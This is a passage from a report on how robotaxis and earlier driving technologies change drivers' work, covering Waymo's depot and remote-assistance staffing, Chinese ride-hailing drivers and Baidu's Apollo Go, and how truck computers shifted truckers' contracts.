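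Forecasts of how soon that will matter differ widely. S&P Global expects robotaxis to make about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041, according to Quartz. The Morningstar analyst KQED interviewed in 2025 expected them to reach about half of the American and Canadian market within ten years. Waymo had hoped to pass a million rides a week by the end of 2026 but is still reporting half that.

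## Who does the remaining human work around robotaxis

Besides driving, an Uber driver cleans and refuels the car, checks the tyres, answers passengers' questions, helps people who struggle to get in, deals with sick passengers, and talks to the police after a crash. When a robotaxi takes over her trips, someone else has to do most of this work, usually under a different contract.

In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), engineers at George Washington University, traced who now does each task that a driver used to do. They took 11 rides in a commercial robotaxi service in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 13 people who knew how such services run. For human-driven services, they relied on two long field studies of taxi and app drivers.

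| Task | Uber or Lyft | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | The car |
| Cleaning, refuelling or charging, start-up checks | Driver | Service technician |
| Helping riders with disabilities, settling quarrels | Driver | Nobody |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Remote agent and app |
| Dealing with crashes and breakdowns | Driver | Field support agent |
| Monitoring the car from a distance and advising it | Nobody | Remote agent |
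| Matching cars to riders, collecting fares | App | App |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

Gig drivers and robotaxi companies both use mechanics, but a gig driver finds and pays her own. The robotaxi companies in the study had at least one on staff, who also maintained the sensors and computers.

Helping passengers in the car is the only task that had disappeared. Companies are designing vehicles with automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but one interviewee thought very little technology could replace a person's help. There may be demand for a human on board. Kaplan's doctoral thesis, *AI Behind the Wheel*, includes a 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, D.C., who on average would pay extra for a driverless ride only if an attendant came too. An attendant would work as many hours as a driver, though, so the operator would save almost nothing on labour.

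The study is small, dates from when robotaxi fleets were tiny, and does not count jobs. It found that some companies employed their service technicians directly and others used outside contractors. It also found that robotaxi companies resemble traditional taxi firms more than they resemble Uber. Taxi firms once owned their cars and employed their drivers, and later began leasing the cars to self-employed drivers. Robotaxi operators own their fleets, as the early taxi firms did.

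### Depot jobs in Nashville

Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive charges, cleans and maintains Waymo's cars in Nashville at an 80,000-square-foot depot near the airport, which was due to open on 12 October (Byrom, 2026, *Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet*). Tamburin and Muller (2026), in *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville*, report that the depot will serve hundreds of Waymos and that some passengers now book them through Lyft's app.

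In *Flexdrive by Lyft's Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville* (Parks, 2026), Flexdrive's chief executive announced more than 70 new full-time jobs in the area this year, including technicians, fleet coordinators and maintenance specialists. Current or former Lyft drivers, who get priority for interviews, had taken half of the full-time depot jobs filled by April. Parks did not say how many jobs that was. If the proportion holds for all 70, about 35 drivers will have moved from gig work to a payroll.

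The work resembles ordinary car upkeep. Chauncy Thompson, a former Lyft driver, inspects, cleans and charges Waymo cars and checks their tyre pressure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that Thompson told Business Insider he strongly prefers this to driving, partly because the hours are consistent. Lyft arranged the interviews, so they are weak evidence of what drivers in general would think of the job.

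The first hire at Lyft's AV depot, Jonathan Baines, had driven for Lyft since 2016 and earned most of his income that way while acting and making music. He had also run operations at Nordstrom, a department store, which probably helped him get a job managing a team that works around the clock. *The unexpected superpower behind Lyft's new AV depot* (Conlisk, 2026), a profile that Lyft published, reports that he still drives for Lyft in his off-hours, so he combines a payroll job with gig work, as many platform workers do.

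Parks did not give the pay, but the earlier example of a driver who grosses $24 an hour and has $12 left after car costs shows roughly what Lyft would have to beat. After payroll tax but before income tax, she keeps about $10.30, the same as an employee earning about $11.20. If car costs are only 40% of her gross, the equivalent wage is about $13.40. A depot job at $18 would therefore leave her much better off per hour, though she would lose the freedom to choose her hours and might still have a car loan.

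Flexdrive's workers are employees of Waymo's vendor, a Lyft subsidiary, rather than of Waymo itself. Tamburin and Muller report that Waymo uses other fleet companies elsewhere, including Avis, Avomo and Moove. These arrangements give Waymo supervised workers without hiring them itself.

Depot work suits employees better than contractors because the operator can keep them busy. Cars constantly need charging and cleaning, and the operator decides when each one comes in, so it can put off cleaning until 3 a.m., which it couldn't do with a passenger's ride. In the introduction's example, an employee became cheaper than a contractor once she was busy more than 83% of the time, and a well-run depot could plausibly keep its staff that busy.

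The other reason to use employees is control over how the work is done. A badly cleaned sensor could take an expensive car off the road, and Waymo and Flexdrive set the training requirements for anyone who handles the vehicles. Such rules would be awkward to impose on a contractor who chooses her own methods.

### Remote assistance

When a Waymo encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it can send a person a request for advice. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained the system in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked seven self-driving companies who their remote workers were and what they did.

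Waymo's software sends each car's request for help to an available agent certified for that kind of question, such as whether the car is clean or how to get around a blockage. The agent answers within seconds and is then available for another request, rather than watching a particular car. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can reject the advice. In most cases, it resolves the problem before an agent replies.

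About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February, when Waymo had just over 3,000 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two Philippine cities, where Waymo oversees them through vendors. McNamara did not say who employs the American half. The Philippine agents need good English, a clean driving record and a local driving licence. An American team of senior agents handles the hardest work, such as collisions, police and towing.

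None of the other six companies uses agents abroad, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, hires its remote staff as employees with benefits and shares. Tesla tries to recruit people with ride-hailing or similar experience. That could open office jobs to displaced Uber drivers, but Tesla did not say how many it has hired.

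All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Markey's office also questioned the assurance that a car will ignore bad advice, because federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The office objects to agents without an American driving licence. If regulators required one, Waymo would probably have to move much of the Philippine work to the United States.

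A small team can serve thousands of cars because any agent can help any car. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical paper, estimated that a fleet of driverless taxis would need well under one remote operator per car. The estimate used New York taxis' mileage and a figure reported by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, for how often its test cars handed control back to a human in 2018.

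Larger support teams spend less of their time idle, as a common rule of thumb for call centres shows. To keep waits rare, the manager schedules the average number of busy agents plus twice the square root of that number. If requests keep 4 agents busy on average, the manager schedules 8, who are idle half the time. If requests keep 49 busy, the manager schedules 63, who are idle only 22% of the time. A robotaxi operator needs more spare staff than this when many cars need help at once, for example after a power cut puts out a district's traffic lights.

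At 78% utilisation, a contractor would be slightly cheaper than an employee on the introduction's figures, at $30 per busy hour against $32. Waymo doesn't publish its agents' utilisation, but if it is near that level, cost alone wouldn't rule out gig work, though the need for control probably does. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. It bans personal phones from the operations floor, retrains everyone twice a year, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. A company with this much control over its agents would find it hard to argue that they were self-employed. Using vendors in a lower-wage country reduces the cost of idle time while keeping the supervision.

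### Eleven dollars to close a door

Some robotaxi problems are too rare and scattered to keep workers waiting nearby. For example, a Waymo can't drive away if a passenger leaves a door open, so Waymo has paid couriers for DoorDash, a food-delivery app, about $11 to go and close it. Waymo has also relied on tow operators who find work through Honk, a roadside assistance app.

An employee who costs $25 an hour would have to close more than two doors an hour, day and night, to be cheaper than paying a courier $11 per door. Even if there were enough open doors, she couldn't close them that fast because she would spend most of her time travelling between them. A courier may already be nearby. Speed also matters because a car that can't move earns nothing and may be blocking a street.

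Shutting a robotaxi's door also needs no supervision, because the car can detect whether the door is shut and the company can pay for the result. The courier needs no training and uses little equipment that could be damaged. Depot work is the opposite on nearly all these points.

The courier earns $11 for a 20-minute errand, but she can't do three in a row, so she doesn't make the $33 an hour that rate implies. She also pays for her own car. Garin and colleagues estimated expenses at 40 to 60% of receipts, which would leave her between $4.40 and $6.60 per errand.

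Towing stays outside the company for a different reason. A tow truck is expensive, and a robotaxi fleet may need one only occasionally in any given neighbourhood. An independent operator can use the truck for other customers the rest of the day, so it makes sense for the operator to own it.

### How many jobs each car supports

Waymo's February figures allow a rough comparison between the people who support its cars and the drivers who would otherwise make the same trips. At the time, it provided about 400,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 cars, or about 133 per car.

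If a human driver makes two trips an hour, as in the earlier examples, those 400,000 rides would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 people working 40 hours a week. Each robotaxi does the work of about 1.7 full-time drivers. Streetsblog California (2026) reports on a study that found Californian robotaxis spend about as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis do. If so, the robotaxi's advantage comes mostly from longer hours, since its 133 weekly trips would take 67 hours at two an hour.

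Waymo had one remote assistance agent on duty for every 43 cars, but it takes several people to cover one position around the clock. Typical shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Covering 70 positions with three shifts a day takes 1,470 shifts a week. If each agent works five shifts a week, that requires about 290 agents, or one for every ten cars, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

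The depots need more people, but how many is less certain. Nashville has about 70 depot jobs for "hundreds" of cars, which could mean 200 or 500. The table scales both ratios to a fleet of 3,000 cars.

| | 500 cars per 70 depot posts | 300 cars | 200 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot posts | 420 | 700 | 1,050 |
| Remote-assistance posts | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| Total | 710 | 990 | 1,340 |
| Posts per car | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
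| Fall from 5,000 full-time drivers | 86% | 80% | 73% |

In the middle column, one support worker replaces about five full-time drivers. If human drivers made 2.5 trips an hour, only 4,000 would be needed, and the number of full-time workers needed would fall by 75% with robotaxis. At 1.5 trips an hour, it would fall by 85%. More than 5,000 people would be affected because many drivers work part-time, but some robotaxi rides are extra trips that no driver would have made.

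The count leaves out field support agents, security guards and people who answer riders' questions, so it overstates the loss. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, counted frontline work more thoroughly, using 27 interviews and their own observations. They estimated that frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76% if robotaxis replaced a traditional taxi service, while the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. For Waymo's losses to be in that range, the middle column would need between 210 and 1,160 more frontline workers, which is possible. However, the two estimates have different starting points, a traditional taxi company and Uber, which are organised differently.

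In the cost model, labour also remains a significant expense for robotaxis, although they still cost less to run than taxis. Costs rise steeply when each worker looks after only a few cars, but firms reach economies of scale fairly quickly. This is mostly because each worker's pay is divided among the cars they look after. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and looks after 5 cars, labour costs $12,000 per car. Doubling that to 10 cars saves $6,000 per car, while going from 40 cars to 80 saves only $750. If all 990 posts in the middle column each cost $60,000 a year, labour would come to about $2.90 a ride, compared with the $12 a trip the human driver earned in the earlier example.

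George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024) quotes Kaplan as warning that it is easy to forget the human labour hidden behind AI. Waymo, by contrast, emphasises the jobs it supports. McNamara told Markey that the company was creating thousands of jobs in America, including for people who build depots and drivers who test the software. Construction jobs end when the depot opens, and test driving depends on how much Waymo is expanding, so these jobs don't show how many people it takes to keep an established fleet running.

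Few of the displaced drivers can get these jobs. If Nashville's fleet reached 300 cars, each making as many trips as Waymo's average, it would do the work of 500 full-time drivers. The 35 former drivers who might work at the depot would be 7% of that number. In their earlier study, Kaplan and Szajnfarber doubted whether many drivers could realistically move into such roles, because taxi and app drivers are often immigrants and members of racial minorities who can't get full-time wage work. The work in the Philippines isn't available to American drivers.

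### Which of these jobs will machines take next

Closing doors is the easiest of these tasks to eliminate, because minivans have had powered doors for years. Adding motors to existing cars may not be worth the money, though. If one ride in 2,000 ended with an open door, a Waymo making 6,900 rides a year would need a courier to close its door three or four times, for roughly $40 in total fees. New vehicles can come with powered doors, so the task will probably fade as operators replace their fleets.

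Remote assistance per mile driven is falling. McNamara wrote that software improvements had materially reduced the rate of requests and that he expected this to continue. The same thing has happened in China. Pony.ai's robotaxis used to request help when they came up behind a street-cleaning truck, and now they go around it on their own, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

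The number of agents could still rise. At February's ratio, Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty and nearly 2,000 people to fill the shifts. For the original 70 desks to be enough, requests per car would have to fall by 85%, ignoring the gains from pooling. Kaplan and colleagues thought the role was unlikely to disappear entirely, because strange situations will always come up on the road, but they expected each agent to cover more cars.

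Depot work is already partly automatable. One interviewee described fitting out fleet vehicles to drive themselves to the charger, through the car wash and back to a parking space. A robotaxi can do this driving without extra equipment. Somebody still has to plug it in, wipe the seats and find the phone that a passenger left behind, unless a robot can do it for less than a technician's wage. These tasks may take a while to automate, because untidy work inside a car is harder to automate than moving the car around a depot.

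Repair work is likely to stay with people longest. In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs*, Burleigh (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, argues that people will still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors. Some companies have worked with community colleges to train mechanics for this work. But if companies automate cleaning and charging first, the remaining jobs will require a course or a qualification, and drivers will find them harder to move into than the depot jobs Lyft is filling now.

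## China's ride-hailing drivers and Baidu's robotaxis

In China, people who lose a payroll job often end up driving for an app, and since 2022 some of those drivers have competed with robotaxis. Bao Zhang lost his job as a software tester and now drives in Beijing from 7 a.m. until nearly midnight. He told Reuters (2026) that he earns about 6,000 yuan ($885) a month after paying for car rental and charging. If he works 26 days a month, that is about 14 yuan ($2) an hour.

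Analysts in the same report point to the property crisis, which wiped out construction jobs, and to manufacturers that shed workers through automation and cost-cutting. They also think AI and weak demand are pushing office workers and graduates into gig work. Laid-off Americans turn to the apps too, but gig work is a much larger part of the Chinese labour market. More than 70% of Chinese ride-hailing drivers were unemployed before they took the job, according to a 2025 report cited in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (刘, 张 and 周, 2026), a study of drivers in four cities. That figure doesn't separate drivers who lost their jobs to machines from those who lost them for other reasons, such as a bricklayer whose building site closed.

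### How many drivers there are

Chinese statistics use the category "flexible employment" for people without a permanent full-time contract, including many self-employed people and part-timers as well as gig workers.

| | Number | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| People in flexible employment | about 200 million | Official estimate |
| People in flexible employment, 2025 | 280 million | Think-tank estimate |
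| Delivery, ride-hailing and similar workers | 84 million | Official estimate |
| Ride-hailing drivers, 2025 | 37.2 million | Think-tank estimate |
| Licensed ride-hailing drivers, 2024 | 7.48 million | Licence count |
| Ride-hailing orders, May 2026 | 977 million | Transport ministry monitoring |

*China to enhance gig workers' welfare* (Wang, 2026) gives the official estimates. The China Research Center for New Forms of Employment, a think tank, also projects 320 million flexible workers for 2026, a figure newspapers often repeat. The newsletter ctexp notes that this is not an official statistic and that the research behind it drew on 28,450 survey responses. The 200 million and 320 million figures come from different sources, so the true growth may be smaller than the difference between them.

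Most of the 37.2 million ride-hailing drivers must drive only now and then, unless the ministry's system misses a great many trips. The ministry's 977 million orders, reported in gmt8press' *Ministry of Transportation* (2026), average about 31.5 million a day, which is less than one per driver. In Shenzhen, the average licensed car completed 13 orders a day in April. At that rate, 2.4 million cars could carry every order in the country.

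Even so, there are too many drivers for the work. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, recruited more than 770,000 new drivers in April and May 2025 alone, according to 刘 and colleagues. National orders hardly changed between December 2025 (963 million) and May 2026. *Shenzhen cites risks for ride-hailing drivers amid market saturation* (Wang, 2026) reports that the city's transport bureau declared its market saturated on 25 May, with 394,872 licensed drivers for 142,247 licensed cars. At least four cities have issued such warnings since April.

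Smaller cities publish similar figures. In Shantou, on the coast of the same province, the average ride-hailing car took 13.6 orders and brought in 235.9 yuan a day in the first half of 2026, according to the city government's half-yearly *汕头市出租汽车市场运行监测指标信息发布报告* (2026). The typical driver did worse than this average, since more than half of the active cars had fewer than ten orders a day. The number of licensed drivers still grew by 9.5% in those six months. In Zibo, an industrial city in the eastern province of Shandong, cars averaged about ten orders a day in early 2025.

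The think tank estimates that ride-hailing pay fell by 1.8% in 2025, while food couriers' hourly pay rose by 11%. These warnings do not limit the number of drivers. A government adviser told Reuters that the authorities only want to make people aware of the risk, because stopping them from driving "would become a social stability issue".

### Apollo Go in Wuhan

Baidu, the search engine company, opened a commercial driverless service called Apollo Go in Wuhan in August 2022. In the last quarter of 2025 it provided 3.4 million fully driverless rides across all its cities, with more than 300,000 in its busiest week, according to FT中文网's *China’s robotaxi race hits a safety pause*. In the first quarter of 2026 it completed 3.2 million rides, over 120% more than a year earlier. These are company figures, and Baidu publishes neither its fleet size nor a separate total for Wuhan. The service handled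 only about 0.12% of China's ride-hailing orders at the end of 2025, so any effect on drivers must be local.

Apollo Go charges less than human drivers, whereas Waymo charges more than Uber. A 10-kilometre Apollo Go ride costs 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in a taxi (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). A Wuhan newspaper reported that one passenger paid about 12 yuan for seven kilometres, nearly half the usual ride-hailing fare. These low prices can hurt even drivers who lose no passengers to robotaxis, because ride-hailing apps may cut their own fares to compete.

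It isn't clear that Baidu can keep charging so little. Its chief executive said in August 2025 that the service was breaking even per car in Wuhan, but 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that this measure covers only the direct costs of operating a car, and that companies calculate it differently. Baidu put the price of its current model at 204,600 yuan in 2024. A car making 20 trips a day, the peak reported for Wuhan, at an assumed 10 yuan each would take in 73,000 yuan a year, so it would need almost three years to earn back its price even if it cost nothing to run.

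In July 2024, complaints from Wuhan's drivers that Apollo Go was taking their work became national news. The authorities let the service keep growing.

New human drivers have probably done more than robotaxis to reduce the number of orders per driver in Wuhan, except perhaps in districts where the robotaxis cluster. Even if all 300,000 rides in Apollo Go's busiest week had been in Wuhan, which is unrealistic, that would be about 43,000 rides a day. At Shenzhen's 13 daily orders per car, this is the work of about 3,300 cars, or about 2% of the 142,000 licensed in Shenzhen, a larger city.

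刘 and colleagues come closest to studying the effect. They interviewed 248 drivers in October and November 2025, 100 of them in Wuhan, where drivers often complained of too many cars and too few orders. They conclude that robotaxis add to the pressure on drivers, who already face an excess of drivers and the cost of meeting licensing rules. However, their evidence on Apollo Go itself is the 12-yuan trip reported by the newspaper. They have no earnings data from before the robotaxis arrived or from a comparable group of drivers. They found interviewees at stations and taxi ranks and through other drivers, so the sample isn't representative.

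### Four months without robotaxis

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). One passenger said he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. The national authorities then stopped issuing permits for driverless vehicles and barred companies from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Permits resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

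凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that people in three of Wuhan's outlying districts could book rides again in early August. But 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that users in one of the three waited a long time without getting a car. Local officials were still describing road tests ahead of a phased commercial return in November. Baidu's third-quarter progress report left out Wuhan and highlighted Shenzhen, where driverless orders rose by about 170% in a quarter. Without the number of cars, outsiders cannot tell whether each one got busier.

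The halt gives researchers a rare chance to measure how robotaxis affect drivers. It took every robotaxi off Wuhan's roads overnight for about four months, which is close to the sudden withdrawal that would best reveal their effect on American drivers. If Apollo Go had been holding down earnings, Wuhan drivers' orders and hourly pay should have risen from April relative to those of drivers in cities without robotaxis. The platforms have the data to check this, but no published study appears to have done so. The think tank's estimate of a 1.8% fall in pay is national and covers the year before the halt, so it can't show whether robotaxis lowered pay in Wuhan.

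Press interviews are a poor substitute for data on drivers' income. One driver told 王's publication that the roads were smoother without the robotaxis, which describes traffic rather than income. Online complaints are even less reliable. 王 reports that paid posters were behind some of the hostile material about Baidu after the outage, and that the company went to the police.

### Why drivers can't easily cut back

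In the earlier worked example, hourly pay recovered after 200 of 1,000 American drivers quit. Chinese drivers may find it harder to quit, partly because so many rent their cars. Among the drivers 刘 and colleagues interviewed, about half of those in ride-hailing and more than 80% of those driving taxis rented their cars.

Drivers who rent their cars owe the same rent however few passengers they carry. Suppose a driver takes in 300 yuan in a ten-hour day, pays 120 yuan in rent and 40 yuan for charging, and keeps 140. If she gets 10% fewer trips, she takes in 270 yuan, spends 36 on charging and keeps 114, which is 19% less. She would have to work about 11 hours to keep 140 again. If she quits instead, she may face a penalty for ending the rental contract early, a risk mentioned in Shenzhen's warning. Owners have a similar problem in Wuhan, where a car must be less than three years old when it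 is first licensed for ride-hailing. A driver who bought a new car to qualify won't want to give it up after a bad month.

The apps also penalise drivers for working less. They give each driver a score based on things like ratings, refused orders and hours worked at busy times, and use it to decide who gets the better trips. One driver told the researchers that a single complaint could lower a driver's score by 12 points, which could take 500 orders to win back. On Didi in Guangzhou, drivers with scores above 603 earned 26% more a week than those below 563, according to Caixin Global's *China's gig economy boom cools, widening a blue-collar divide* (2026). Some of that gap may be because high scorers drive more. Still, the system removes much of the freedom over hours that American drivers value. Most of the interviewees worked 10 to 14 hours a day.

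Most of these drivers are not employees of the platform, so they lack a minimum wage and also the pensions, medical cover, unemployment insurance and other benefits that in China come mainly through an employer. According to Reuters, full contributions would cost a delivery worker about 10% of income and the employer roughly a quarter of that income. Someone who leaves a payroll job paying 8,000 yuan a month to drive could therefore lose about 2,000 yuan a month in employer contributions, on top of any fall in pay.

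Gig workers can join the employees' pension scheme voluntarily, but only 70.6 million flexible workers had done so by the end of 2024. That is under 30% of all flexible workers, based on the total of 240 million that 刘 and colleagues use. Most migrant workers pay into a basic scheme instead, which can pay as little as 163 yuan a month. Many don't want to pay more. In a Peking University survey of 30,000 delivery workers, fewer than 10% supported compulsory contributions.

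Displaced workers who start driving are not counted as unemployed, because China counts anyone who works at least one hour a week as employed. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China's push for 'flexible work' masks surging unemployment* (2026) argues that much of this work is disguised unemployment. The official unemployment rate, which has stayed at around 5 to 6% for a decade, therefore doesn't show how many former factory and office workers are now driving.

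### What the government is doing

The Chinese state controls the supply of both ride-hailing cars and robotaxis. Cities license ride-hailing drivers and vehicles, and national ministries can freeze robotaxi permits, as they did in spring 2026. The state also relies on ride-hailing to provide work for people without jobs, which gives it a reason to slow robotaxis down if they threaten too many drivers. There is little sign of this so far, since the 2024 complaints didn't stop Apollo Go and the 2026 freeze was about safety.

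National policy on platform workers has mostly tried to improve gig work rather than turn it into employment. The main measures that 刘 and colleagues describe are:

- **Injury cover.** A pilot scheme began with seven platforms in seven provinces and cities in 2022, reached 17 provinces by July 2025 and is due to cover every province this year. It includes ride-hailing, delivery and local freight, and insures a worker from the moment she accepts an order.
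- **Platform fees.** A transparency campaign has brought the main ride-hailing companies' cut below 30% of the fare, and some provinces have set a limit of 27%.
- **Algorithms.** Trial guidelines from the national trade union federation and three other bodies set out how platforms and workers should negotiate over trip allocation, pay, hours and penalties.

In its draft work report in March, the government promised new policies to bring flexible workers into social insurance (Cheng, 2026, *New forms of employment set to receive solid govt support*). The hard part is deciding who would pay the employer's share, since platforms that had to contribute the equivalent of a quarter of drivers' pay might take on fewer drivers.

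None of these measures is aimed at drivers who lose work to robotaxis. Injury insurance, for example, pays nothing to a driver who stops getting orders. 刘 and colleagues propose that cities like Wuhan offer displaced drivers temporary income support or retraining while robotaxis spread.

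## How truck computers and ride-hailing apps changed drivers' contracts

Unlike robotaxis, two earlier technologies kept human drivers but changed their contracts. The computers that American trucking companies began installing in their trucks in the late 1980s moved truckers towards payroll jobs. Ride-hailing apps, which spread across the country after 2010, brought more than a million extra people into self-employed driving. Both technologies let companies monitor drivers remotely, and the reasons they had opposite effects on contracts help to predict who will own and maintain driverless trucks.

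### Two ways to employ a trucker

A carrier is a company that moves freight. Some of its truckers are company drivers, employees who drive the carrier's trucks. Others are owner-operators, who drive their own trucks and usually work as independent contractors.

In the 1980s, a trucking company knew little about what happened to a truck between departure and arrival. A truck lasts longest at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to go fast, take a long break and still arrive on time. Holmström and Milgrom's solution is to have the driver own the truck, so that she pays for the wear.

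Driver ownership causes a different problem on the way home. After a delivery 400 miles away, the truck needs a return load, which truckers call a backhaul. The carrier's dispatcher, who matches trucks to loads, often doesn't find one until about when the truck arrives. A company driver who refuses it has to quit and find her own way home. An owner-operator can refuse the load and drive off, a custom known as "no forced dispatch". The dispatcher may have no other driver in the area, so he has to persuade her, promise better loads later or pay more.

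The computers came in two types. Trip recorders cost about $500 in 1992 and logged speed, hard braking, idling and the length of each stop. The driver handed over a disk or cartridge at the end of the trip. Electronic vehicle management systems cost $3,000 to $4,000 and recorded the same things, but also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher in real time and carried text messages. Without these systems, drivers far from the dispatcher had to pull over and phone in every three or four hours.

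A trip recorder lets the carrier check how an employee drives, which weakens the main argument for drivers owning their trucks. It does not address refused loads. The invented yearly costs below show where that should matter.

| | Extra wear if the carrier owns the truck | Extra wear with a recorder | Refused loads if the driver owns it | Cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long haul, ordinary trailer | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Owner-operator, then company driver |
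| 100-mile haul, ordinary trailer | $1,500 | $500 | $2,000 | Company driver throughout |
| Long haul, logging trailer | $3,000 | $1,000 | $300 | Owner-operator throughout |

The recorder saves the most on long hauls, where a driver has more opportunity to speed and rest. A logging trailer usually comes back empty, so there is no return load to argue about. On these figures, the recorder changes the contract only on long hauls with an ordinary trailer.

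### Monitoring put truckers on the payroll

The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard tested this reasoning in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), using a Census Bureau survey of truck owners. They compared 19,308 tractor-trailers from 1987, when almost none had a computer, with 35,204 from 1992. By then, about 35% of company drivers' trucks on hauls of 500 miles or more had a computer, compared with 10% of owner-operators' trucks.

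| Usual distance from base | Share driven by owner-operators, 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership of trucks fell while truck computers spread. To test whether the computers caused the decline, Baker and Hubbard sorted trucks into narrow groups, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans from California, and checked whether driver ownership fell most in the groups where computers spread fastest. They compared each group with itself five years earlier, so permanent differences between groups, such as those between hauling food and hauling steel, don't affect the results.

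The owner-operator share did fall most in those groups. A rise in computer use from zero to 20% of trucks went with an 8% fall in the share, from 14.6% to about 13.5%. On long hauls the fall was 15%. A different statistical method, which included thousands of smaller groups, gave falls of 13% and 17%, respectively.

Carriers might still have bought computers because they were already moving to company drivers, so Baker and Hubbard used the type of cargo to predict who would install them. For example, insurers and some customers want records of how a truck carrying petrol or chemicals was driven, which is a reason to install a computer whoever owns the truck. Using this method, Baker and Hubbard estimated that computers cut the owner-operator share by 2.3 percentage points, about half of the total fall. Across all their estimates, they attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to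 computers.

The details fit the theory fairly well. Driver ownership fell with computer use for trailers that could carry a return load, but not for logging, livestock, grain and dump trailers. Fuel use also suggests that employees drove better when their employer could check. Among company drivers, long-haul trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than those without. Among owner-operators, the gain was 0.13 miles. Better maintenance could explain a gain for both groups, so better driving might explain only the 0.16-mile difference. At a dollar a gallon, that difference would have saved $620 a year on a truck covering 100,000 miles, which is more than the recorder cost. The difference is only weakly significant, though, because few owner-operators had recorders.

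The evidence is weaker for short hauls, where the estimates point the opposite way. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to a bias that comes from grouping trucks. A simpler model that includes every group finds no clear effect either, which they attribute to the many groups that had no owner-operators to begin with, so the number could not fall. Preliminary figures for 1992 to 1997 showed a smaller overall effect, since few carriers were adding trip recorders by then.

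### Coordination sent work to outside carriers

The same computers also affected which company employed a trucker. A shipper (a business with goods to move) can run its own trucks or hire a carrier. Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied this choice in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, using the surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997. In all three, shippers' own fleets had about half of all tractor-trailers.

Shippers often run their own trucks because they want drivers to do more than drive. A driver who delivers groceries may also unload and sort them. That makes her harder to manage, since she can spend too long unloading and make up the time by speeding. A trip recorder makes these mixed jobs easier to supervise because it shows how long she spent driving and how long at each stop.

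A hired carrier is better at keeping trucks full. It deals with many shippers, so it knows who might have a return load, and it earns more when it finds one because it owns the truck. Real-time tracking makes the search for return loads more productive. In separate work, Thomas Hubbard estimated that by 1997 tracking systems had increased loaded miles by 13% among the trucks that had them.

Baker and Hubbard found that, as expected, monitoring favoured shippers' own fleets and coordination favoured hired carriers. Groups of trucks in which trip-recorder use rose by an extra 20 percentage points moved about 2 points further towards shippers' own fleets. Switching 20% of trucks from recorders to tracking systems went with a 3-point move towards hired carriers. The monitoring effect appeared mainly with packaged food and mixed cargo, which drivers can usefully unload, and disappeared for bulky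 goods such as timber and machinery.

Estimates of the combined effect on the industry range from modest to large. Shippers' own fleets grew from 50.1% of tractor-trailers in 1987 to 54.6% in 1992, then shrank to 51.7% in 1997. In the simpler estimates, computers account for about one percentage point of the later fall. Another method implies that the share would have reached almost 60% without them, but its estimates are imprecise, and Baker and Hubbard give them little weight.

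Shippers' fleets use only company drivers, so when a shipper switched to a hired carrier, the work usually moved from the shipper's payroll to the carrier's, as when a company outsources its cleaning. Owner-operators played little part in this shift, and excluding them didn't change the results.

### Uber's arrival, city by city

In 2010, before ride-hailing apps, the American taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 drivers on payrolls and 163,000 who worked for themselves. The apps made this mostly self-employed trade several times larger. Its number of self-employed people rose from 209,000 in 2013 to 683,000 in 2016 and 1.3 million in 2019, while self-employment in all other industries grew by 13% over the same six years.

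In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) measured Uber's effects using its staggered spread across American cities. By their count, Uber reached two metropolitan areas in 2011, seven more in 2012, ten in 2013 and 51 in 2014. They linked self-employed drivers' tax records to wage records from 2010 to 2016, so they could follow the same people before and after Uber came to their city.

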